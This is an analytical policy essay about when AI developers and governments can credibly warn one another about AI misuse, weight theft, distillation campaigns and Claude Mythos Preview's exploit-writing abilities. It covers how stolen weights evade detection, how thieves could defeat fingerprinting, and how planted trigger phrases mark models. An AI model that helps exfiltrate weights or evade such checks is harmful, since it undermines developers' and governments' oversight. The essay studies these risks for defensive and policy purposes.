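Terrorists who use a model to help make a contagious biological weapon would more clearly threaten both states. A state might expect a group it sponsored to spare it, but an infection would be much harder to direct than a hacker.

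The sender often has to decide whether to warn before it knows who is responsible. The yes/no game can illustrate the problem with the earlier values, s = 10 and k = 3. If the culprits are criminals, an honest warning that the receiver believes leaves the sender 7 better off than silence. Now suppose that the receiver's own spies may be responsible. A warning would then tip them off, and the sender might end up 20 worse off because it could no longer watch them. If g is the probability that the spies are responsible, the sender gains on average from warning only if

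7(1 − g) ≥ 20g

This requires g to be no more than 7/27, or about 26%. A sender that sees a one-in-three chance that the receiver is behind the campaign will stay silent, even though criminals are more likely to be responsible, in which case a warning would help both sides. Investigators could once use an attack's sophistication to narrow down the suspects, but Anthropic now considers that clue unreliable.

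The sender may be able to give a useful warning that reveals less. It could describe the software flaw the hackers were exploiting, and how to repair it, without accusing anyone or explaining how it discovered the campaign. The receiver's engineers could test the flaw for themselves. If the receiver's spies were responsible, they would learn that one of their methods was no longer secret, but not how the sender had been watching them. If limiting the warning in this way reduced the sender's loss from 20 to 5, the sender would gain on average from warning as long as g was no more than 7/12, or about 58%.

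## Theft of a model's weights

Anthropic could cut the spies off from Claude by closing their accounts, because they could use it only through those accounts. Someone who steals a model's weights has a copy of the model itself, so the developer can't switch it off or see what the thief does with it. The thief can also train the copy to stop refusing dangerous requests.

### Why the theft is hard to see

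Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the developer's service runs as before. Any proof of the theft is in the developer's own logs, which record who opened the file and how much data left the network. A foreign government can't see those logs, and a skilled thief may have altered them.

The size of the file gives some protection. Kimi K2, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has a trillion parameters and takes up about a terabyte. But a thief could send out a terabyte in about 12 days at one megabyte per second, a rate that might go unnoticed in a big company's traffic.

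Insiders are even harder to spot because they have permission to open the files. In 2024, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to the indictment, he began copying files in May 2022, and Google found out in December 2023. The files described Google's chips and data centres, not a model's weights, but an insider could copy weights in much the same way.

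No developer of a leading closed model (one whose weights are kept private) appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Two other kinds of event are often reported as theft, but neither involves taking the weights.

### Using a model without permission

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, but a few members of a private chat group gained access the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group was still using the model when Bloomberg published the story, though not for cyberattacks.

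The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes people using the model, not copying it. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic could end this kind of access by closing the route, but it could not have recalled a copy of the weights.

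David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. He may be right that a state would have found it easy, but he offered no evidence that one had done so, and a government warned with his remark would have nothing to check.

### Training a rival on a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a developer's model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies. The resulting imitation has its own weights, and the original model's developer has a record of every question.

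On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly bought access from resellers that ran large networks of such accounts, one of them with more than 20,000 at once, and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

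| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it allegedly wanted | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding topics that China censors | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods, which request data linked to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
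| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the suspicious traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. This is consistent with distillation, but ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the shift is weak evidence on its own.

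Anthropic said it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it described the evidence without releasing the logs, so outsiders could check very little. Even with the logs, they could have confirmed that a company had collected Claude's answers, but not how much those answers had improved its models. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the Chinese laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. It used this claim to argue for restricting chip exports, so it stood to gain from being believed. Fortune (2026) reported the accusations alongside Anthropic's own copyright settlement.

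None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Those complaints give some support to Anthropic's account, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete with the companies they accused. Anthropic later accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a larger campaign. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that the count reached 151 million exchanges between May and July and that Alibaba did not immediately comment.

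By April the American government was also making the accusation, when Axios reported a White House warning about large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model and called this stealing. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes AI experts who called the accusation "reckless", complained that it came without justification and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained a new model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had come out on 15 July. Those dates are weak evidence against distillation, because Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June and a company can add another model's answers late in training.

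In September, three American agencies made the accusation formal in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies were the NSA, the FBI and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cyber defence. The advisory names six companies and says the Chinese government was probably aware of what they were doing. It also lists the models that some of them targeted, which gives outsiders something to check. It says DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the sources it lists include Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. The agencies may just have given the wrong dates, but a sceptical reader in Beijing would notice the mistake.

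China's government gave two answers that are somewhat inconsistent. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called on the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, though she said she hadn't read the reports. The Commerce Ministry also called the charge groundless, but much of its answer disputed whether the alleged conduct would matter, defending distillation as a common practice that American companies use too (*China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

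This dispute could make a warning about real weight theft harder to believe. American officials have already used "stealing" and "heist" to describe distillation, which doesn't involve copying the weights, so Beijing may take a report of stolen weights as another complaint about distillation. Twelve days after the advisory, the US Treasury secretary said Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, quote a consultant who thought the two sides could leave distillation to later meetings.

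### When the file surfaces

A theft is much easier to check if somebody publishes the weights. This has happened at least twice, although neither case involved a hacker taking the weights of a leading closed model.

In February 2023 Meta announced Llama, a family of models whose weights it would give to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone could download them. People with approved copies could check the leaked files against their own, and at least one reported a match. Meta didn't explicitly confirm the leak at first, but said some people had tried to get around its approval process. It later asked websites to remove copies. Because so many people had legitimate access, the files were easy to authenticate but the leaker was hard to identify.

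The second case began in late January 2024, when an unknown user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that it performed well and used the same instruction format as models from the French company Mistral. They suspected a leak but had no original to compare it with. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old Mistral model. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a file. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the copy.

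Outsiders could verify the Llama leak because they had the original weights. They reasonably suspected that miqu was also a leaked model, but they couldn't be sure until its developer, Mistral, confirmed it.

### What fingerprinting can establish

Model fingerprinting methods test whether one model comes from another. If the tester has both sets of weights, the evidence can be very strong. Each layer of a model contains thousands of interchangeable units, and chance events at the start of training determine which unit does which job. A copy keeps the original's order, so its first unit resembles the original's first unit, and so on, while in a separately trained model any order is equally likely. Even with ten units, the probability that all of them would line up by chance is 1 in 10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million.

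A thief can shuffle a stolen model's units without changing how the model behaves. Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford designed a test that can detect the copy's connection to the original despite shuffling (*Independence Tests for Language Models*, 2025). Further training doesn't usually hide the connection either.

If the thief only lets people send questions to the stolen model, the developer needs a mark that appears in the answers. Jiashu Xu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase, and that the reply survives a good deal of further training. The developer can later reveal the phrase, and anyone with access to the suspect model can try it. But a dishonest developer could find a phrase that happens to produce an odd reply from a rival's published model and claim to have planted it. Developers could rule this out by depositing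 their phrases with a third party before any theft.

Weaker statistical evidence leads to disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived one of its models from Alibaba's Qwen. The group had compared the spread of the weights in each layer, which might be similar in models of similar design even if neither was derived from the other. Huawei denied the claim. Both companies had published their weights, so other researchers could run their own comparisons.

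Fingerprinting, which compares models' weights, can distinguish weight theft from ordinary distillation, because a distilled model's weights are normally unrelated to the original's. But a thief could keep the stolen model private and train a new one on its answers. The new model's weights wouldn't match the stolen ones, and the victim would have no record of the thief's questions. Even a perfect match wouldn't show who had copied the weights, or whether the person who published them was the thief.

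The table grades the claims in a warning for a government that had no part in the theft.

| Claim | While the thief keeps the file private | After somebody publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the weights | Only through access the developer controls | By evidence handed over, such as a secret phrase to try on the file |
| A particular group did it | Only through access the developer controls, and then only in part | The same |
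| The model is dangerous | Only through access the developer controls | By its own observation |
| No further copies exist | Not at all | Its own observation shows that this is false |

### One theft, three culprits

Suppose an American developer finds that a contractor's account copied its best model to a server in a third country, rented under a false name, and can't trace the theft any further. Washington is deciding whether to tell Beijing. In the yes/no game, it should tell Beijing if k, what it loses when the receiver takes precautions, is no greater than s, its shared stake. Suppose k is 3, to account for the embarrassment and for revealing that a copy exists.

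If a Chinese agency has the stolen weights, s is zero, as it is when the receiver's own spies run a misuse campaign. The theft may have hurt the United States badly, but telling Beijing about it undoes none of the damage.

If a state other than China has the stolen weights, it might use the model to break into Chinese networks. China could prepare by patching its software. A successful attack would also do some harm to American companies that trade with China, so s is above zero, but it might be only 1 between rivals. For a close ally, it could easily exceed 3.

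The third possibility is that a criminal group has the file and threatens to publish it unless the developer pays. Publication would expose both countries to anyone who wanted to misuse the model. Suppose publication would mean a loss of 20 for the United States, the criminals have an even chance of carrying out the threat, and Chinese police could stop them. Then s is half of 20, or 10.

| Who has the weights | Evidence in the developer's logs | s | k | Does the sender warn? |
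|---|---|---|---|---|
| The receiver | A copy went to a rented server | 0 | 3 | No |
| Another state | A copy went to a rented server | 1 | 3 | No |
| Criminals whom the receiver can stop | A copy went to a rented server | 10 | 3 | Yes |

The second column is the same in all three cases, so better proof of the copying wouldn't help Washington work out which case it was in. If Washington thinks all three are equally likely, s averages about 3.7 and a warning is barely worth giving. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that China has the file and a 25% chance of each of the other cases, the average falls to 2.75 and it stays silent. Beijing may be better placed to judge. If it knows that none of its agencies took the file, it can rule out the first case, although it can't easily prove this to Washington.

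In the criminal case, a warning could also give China the weights, because Chinese police who seized the criminals' server would have them. If the United States put the loss from this at 15, k would rise to 18 and the United States would no longer warn China, even though publication threatened both countries. It could ask the police to destroy the file, but could not check that nobody had kept a copy. A warning that only advised China to repair its software would avoid this problem, but would not prevent publication. The problem would be smaller if China already had a model nearly as good, or if the criminals were in a country that both governments trusted to deal with them.

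After publication, k falls because there is little left to hide. But s falls too, because the receiver can't prevent something that has already happened. Only the harm that would spread back from an unprepared receiver remains. A warning could still be useful if the developer knew which flaws the model was good at exploiting and could say what to repair first.

### Why a victim may stay silent

A company that reports a theft admits that its security failed, which may worry its customers and investors and help its rivals. In July 2024 The New York Times reported a lesser theft at OpenAI. Early the previous year, a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology from a staff forum, but hadn't reached the systems that held the models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no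 customer data and was probably a private individual without links to a foreign government, though the culprit's identity is usually the hardest claim to check.

Announcing the theft could also make matters worse. Other spies and criminals would learn that a copy existed outside the developer's defences, and the thief might guard it less well than the developer did or be willing to sell it. The thief would learn that investigators were looking, and might move the file before they found it. These are good reasons to wait, but a company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment could give the same ones.

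Outsiders can conclude very little from a developer's silence. As in Dye's model, the developer may have suffered no theft, failed to notice one, or decided not to disclose it. Laws that require developers to report thefts can address only the last case.

A developer can make a later warning of theft easier to believe by preparing in advance. It could plant a secret phrase in every new model and deposit the phrase with a body that other governments trust. That body could then use the phrase to test any suspicious file. If all developers did this routinely, depositing a phrase would not indicate whether a theft had taken place.

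## A newly found hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

A developer may want to warn about something its model could do, before anybody has done it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic wasn't reporting an attack, but it expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some of them to be less careful about who used theirs.

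### What Anthropic announced

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to crash a machine or take it over. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could do both for every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. In a test on flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview wrote 181 when the team repeated the test. The test environment lacked some of the real browser's defences.

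Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so any developer that improves its model's coding may also be improving its ability to hack. The ability also took little skill to use. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

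Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that its skill at writing exploits was one of the main reasons, and that they worried most about its ability to combine several steps into a complete attack. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), selected organisations would instead use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic launched the project with 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

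By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical. In June Anthropic gave another 150 organisations access, The Next Web reported. Then, on 12 June, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to stop giving anyone outside the United States access to its most advanced models. According to Fortune (2026), the order also covered foreign citizens inside the country, including Anthropic employees, and the company suspended access for everyone in response. By October Anthropic was again taking applications from security professionals for three levels of access.

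### Flaws that anyone could test

The flaws were the easiest evidence for an outsider to check. Carlini and colleagues described several that the software's maintainers had already fixed. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, was 16 years old. Both programs are open source, so a government could install the old version, test for the flaw, install the fix and test again without Anthropic's help.

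Such a test shows that a flaw is real, but not how Anthropic found it. Carlini and colleagues say that the model needed no human help after the first instruction, and that the thousand runs that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000 in total. Outsiders can't check either claim. A team of human experts could have found the same flaws and credited the model, although the number of flaws makes this implausible.

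In April more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They partly solved the problem by publishing hashes, which are short strings of characters that a standard program computes from files. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. Anthropic could publish a document's hash in April and the document after the repair. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the document in April.

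The April post included 15 hashes, for flaws and exploits in web browsers, operating systems, cryptography software and a smartphone's lock screen, among other things. Anthropic promised to reveal the document behind each hash within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Until then, a hash is of little use to a receiver, because it doesn't help with repairs and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the file behind it could be empty. It can expose a bluff later, because if Anthropic had invented the flaws, it would have had none to show at the deadline.

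Anthropic has since expanded the 15 hashes into a public ledger. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company publishes the document behind an entry when the period for private repairs ends, and a reader can then compare its hash with the one in the ledger. Hashes stay in the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws the finding, so it can't publish thousands of guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it (Anthropic, 2026), so a cautious reader would rely on the date when somebody outside the company saved a copy of the ledger.

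The ledger covers flaws in open-source software that any Claude model found, not just Mythos Preview. On 2 November it showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models reported | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of what they reviewed. Anthropic hired them, but they had to reproduce each flaw, and maintainers would notice if many of the reports were wrong. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without this check. Only about 12% of the reported flaws had been repaired, so the public could test only a small part of the total.

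VulnCheck (2026), a security company that works from the public ledger, made much the same complaint about five months after the launch, when maintainers had repaired 202 of 26,153 findings, or 0.8%. In June VulnCheck had noticed that ten findings were still secret after Anthropic's own 90-day deadline, and that the ledger omitted the one officially numbered flaw in the first Glasswing report, though the November version includes it. Bruce Schneier was harsher, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that it was "a big problem" that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Overworked volunteers maintain much open-source software, so the low repair rate doesn't show that the flaws are imaginary, but it did leave outsiders with less to check than Anthropic's headline numbers implied.

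### Tests of the model itself

Only people Anthropic had chosen could run the model, which was the only way to learn how good it was in general. Glasswing's members tried it on their own software, but Anthropic at first required them to keep their discoveries confidential. Anthropic relaxed the rule after critics objected that smaller organisations might be left exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

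The UK AI Security Institute also had access. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

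In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about 15 sets of hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, a confusion Epoch AI traced to testers' use of two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, but Glasswing's members received a later and much stronger one. The later version also completed a second simulated network, which the model had failed to complete in the institute's first tests.

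Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing had also paid for a huge amount of searching, so this rise is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small, freely downloadable models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

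The most informative case was curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Curl is only one program, and the earlier checks made it a hard test, but the result fits Epoch AI's view that older models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's practical advantage may have been fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, which save human reviewers time.

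For this review, Epoch AI collected results from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and others with access to Mythos Preview rather than running the model itself. A reader could therefore repeat its arithmetic but not the tests. Its conclusion about exploits is still fairly solid, because results from several separate testers supported it.

### What China could check, and how it reacted

No Chinese organisation was among Glasswing's named partners. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the model in April, at a private meeting in Singapore. Anthropic refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House's National Security Council was alarmed.

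| Claim | What a government without access could check in April | And in November |
|---|---|---|
| The published flaws are real | By evidence handed over | The same, for several hundred more |
| Anthropic has found thousands of other serious flaws | Not at all, although 15 hashes promised later proof | By evidence handed over, but only for the flaws it has revealed |
| The model found them without human help | Only through access Anthropic controls | The same |
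| It exploits flaws far better than earlier models | Only through access Anthropic controls | The same, with more testers' results to compare |
| The people using it are defending, not attacking | Not at all | Not at all |

Despite this, Chinese commentators mostly believed the announcement. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected their reactions in April and found that few of them loudly doubted the model's abilities, even though some in China call Claude the "anti-China AI". The commentators disagreed more about Anthropic's motives. One technology outlet suggested Anthropic could now collect "protection money" from companies that wanted to be safe. An anonymous security researcher thought it sensible to let big companies check their systems first.

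Analysts in China for IDC, a consulting firm, worried about being left out. China's banks, power companies, government offices and hospitals use the same open-source programs and operating systems as everyone else, and Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in them. Glasswing's members could learn about those flaws early and repair their systems, while Chinese companies would have to search for the flaws themselves and so would stay vulnerable for longer.

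By August, Chinese officials were worried that models like Mythos could serve as offensive weapons, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*. They also asked why Anthropic wouldn't let China use the model for normal purposes. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which summarises the same Bloomberg report, adds that officials were drafting sanctions to use if Washington acted first against Chinese AI companies. In September Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an official journal as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen didn't allege that anyone had used either model against China.

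So China seems to have believed that the model was dangerous, which it could partly check, but doubted that the model's users meant only to defend themselves, which it had no way to check. This is reasonable. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and the Commerce Department's order in June gave Beijing another reason to think that Washington took the model seriously. The order doesn't prove what the model can do, because it could also have come from a wish to keep any advanced technology from rivals.

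### Was it "fear-based marketing"?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview on 21 April, according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he had an interest in belittling the model, just as Anthropic had an interest in impressing customers and investors.

If the charge means that Anthropic invented or greatly exaggerated the danger, the evidence is mostly against it. The AI Security Institute, which doesn't profit from Claude, found a clear improvement. Epoch AI tested whether the claims were hype and concluded that, for exploits, they were not. Maintainers have fixed hundreds of real flaws. OpenAI's behaviour also suggests that it took the general danger seriously. In February it had started a programme to give trusted security professionals special access to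 its models for cyber defence, and it expanded the programme a week after Anthropic's announcement.

The charge is stronger against the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. Schneier flatly denied that it was better at this than other models, and the curl case supports him. An announcement can also be both true and good advertising. A Chinese technology blogger quoted by ChinaTalk observed that Anthropic wouldn't let people use its strongest model but told them exactly how strong it was. The blogger also pointed to the price Glasswing's members would pay once their free use ran out, which was about 67% more than the blogger's figure for Opus 4.6.

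### How a true warning can speed up a rival

A competitor that learns about a dangerous ability also learns that somebody has built a model good enough to have it, and may hurry to catch up. Anthropic may not have wanted this side effect of advertising the ability. Haotian Ding, of the School of Finance at Renmin University of China, modeled the problem as a disclosure game with two audiences: defenders, who take precautions, and a rival, who decides whether to speed up.

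The game has four steps.

1. A laboratory tests its model and may find proof of a hazard. It also knows whether its research is advanced, meaning that it has a valuable lead which a rival could still overcome.
2. If it has found a hazard, it chooses whether to publish the proof. A warning proves the hazard but doesn't mention the laboratory's progress.
3. Defenders who hear a warning take precautions, which make an accident less likely.
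4. The rival sees either a warning or silence. It then keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its research, which makes an accident more likely.

The warning gives the rival a reason to slow down and a reason to speed up. It confirms that the technology is dangerous, so rushing is riskier. But advanced laboratories find hazards more often than others do, so the warning also suggests that the sender is ahead. Let q be the probability that a laboratory is advanced, given that it has found a hazard. Let u be the lowest value of q at which the rival would accelerate after a warning. Ding derives u from the value of accelerating if the sender is advanced (v_H), the value if the sender is not (v_L), the ordinary cost of accelerating (c), and the extra risk once the hazard is certain (h).

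u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

Warnings set off a race only if q > u.

In Ding's example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u is 60%. A fifth of laboratories find a hazard. Of those, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. Before any news, the rival puts the probability that the laboratory is advanced at 22%. It would accelerate only if that probability were at least 36%, so it keeps to its plan. Proof of a hazard raises the threshold to 60%. But if every laboratory that found a hazard published it, a publication would raise the rival's estimate to 70%, and the rival would accelerate.

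Laboratories can foresee this. An advanced laboratory has a lead to protect, so it loses 3 if the rival chases it, while any other laboratory loses only 1. Preparing the warning also takes each laboratory some effort, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 on the same scale. Suppose that a laboratory gains 4 from warning and that the rival accelerates after every warning. An advanced laboratory would then warn only if the effort were below 1, which happens one time in 12, and the others would warn if it were below 3, which happens three times in 12. The rival's estimate of the chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory would therefore fall to about 44%, and the rival would no longer gain by accelerating.

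The rival therefore can't always accelerate, but it can't always hold back either, because then advanced laboratories would warn as often as the others and its estimate would return to 70%. In the only stable outcome, the rival accelerates after about 61% of warnings, which keeps just enough advanced laboratories silent for its estimate to be exactly 60%. Outsiders might most want to hear about the advanced laboratories' discoveries, but only 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a hazard give a warning, compared with 28% of the others.

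A government might address this by rewarding laboratories that warn. The reward produces more warnings, but it also leads more of the advanced laboratories to warn, so a warning becomes a better sign that the sender is ahead. The rival then accelerates more often, until enough advanced laboratories stop warning. Ding assumes that the precautions after a warning cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and that a race raises it by 4, so warnings reduce accidents only if the rival accelerates after fewer than 75% of them. The table shows what happens as the reward grows. The last row counts all laboratories, including those that found nothing.

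| | No reward | Reward of 1.725 | Reward of 3.25 | Reward of 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's total gain from warning | 0.75 | 2.475 | 4 | 7 |
| Advanced laboratories that warn, if they find a hazard | 3% | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that warn, if they find a hazard | 5% | 18% | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 11% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

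A moderate reward is best here, and a large one is worse than having no warnings. A government might not notice the race speeding up, because it would see more warnings, all of them true, and the share from advanced laboratories stays at 60% in the first three columns.

Ding finds that when laboratories get no reward for warning, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident. This is because a laboratory that gains only a safer world from warning won't accept the drawbacks unless the warning makes the world safer on balance. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory has another reason to warn, and Ding lists publicity as one. If Altman was even partly right about Anthropic's motives, the announcement might have made an accident more likely even though the hazard was real.

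Ding's more promising remedy is to add a confidential way to warn defenders, which advanced laboratories can use to avoid alerting the rival. With a reward of 3.25, the rival accelerates after 8% of public warnings instead of 61%, and accidents fall by more than six times as much. Anthropic did something similar when it sent unpatched flaws privately to maintainers, but it announced the model's abilities publicly at the same time.

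### How well the model fits Mythos Preview

The model has one sender and one rival, while Anthropic had several competitors in the United States and China. More rivals presumably raise the chance that at least one would accelerate, which would give an advanced laboratory more reason to stay silent. Ding also assumes that a warning fully proves the hazard, but in April Anthropic could show less than 1% of the flaws it had found.

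The most important difference is that the rival in Ding's account can only infer the sender's progress, whereas Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning, so competitors didn't need to infer much. Ding acknowledges this, and says nobody can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that rivals respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI reported that it began intensive work on a famous mathematics problem about the Navier–Stokes equations within days of hearing rumours that somebody else had made a breakthrough.

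The Chinese evidence is also ambiguous. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and universities responding to the new threat by building their own AI agents, for attack as well as defence. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that one Chinese company claimed to find flaws on nearly the same scale, but the claim came so soon after Anthropic's announcement that the work had probably begun before it. Ding recommends comparing a rival's actions with the plans it already had, and separating attempts to catch up from purely defensive measures, but outsiders rarely have the information to do either.

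China was both a defender and a rival, roles that Ding assigns to separate parties. Its hospitals needed the repairs and its AI companies were among the competitors, so a private message to Beijing about a dangerous ability would also inform the rival. A confidential channel between the two governments therefore can't provide the benefit Ding finds, unless the message describes the flaws without revealing what found them.

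### The same software in every country

The hazard was nearly worldwide. OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux run in both China and the United States, and a criminal with a similar model could use the same exploit in both countries. Using the same software doesn't by itself give the two states a shared stake, but when the software is open source, it is hard for one state to keep a fix from the other for long. Maintainers publish the new code when they repair a program, and a Chinese hospital can install it on the same day as an American one.

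Publishing a flaw also means the hospital has to install the repair before attackers exploit the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the official number of a known flaw and the code that repaired it, and the model wrote a working exploit by itself. One of the harder cases took less than a day and cost under $2,000. A country that is slow to install repairs could therefore be in more danger after a flaw becomes public than before. Glasswing's members could prepare in advance, which is why IDC's analysts objected to China's exclusion.

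The published flaws fit a disclosure game better than cheap talk, because Anthropic could hide a flaw but couldn't fake one. Chinese engineers could act on the evidence even if they distrusted the company. But outsiders couldn't infer bad news from Anthropic's silence about the other 99%, because it had a good reason to withhold them. They couldn't tell whether those flaws were as serious as the published ones.

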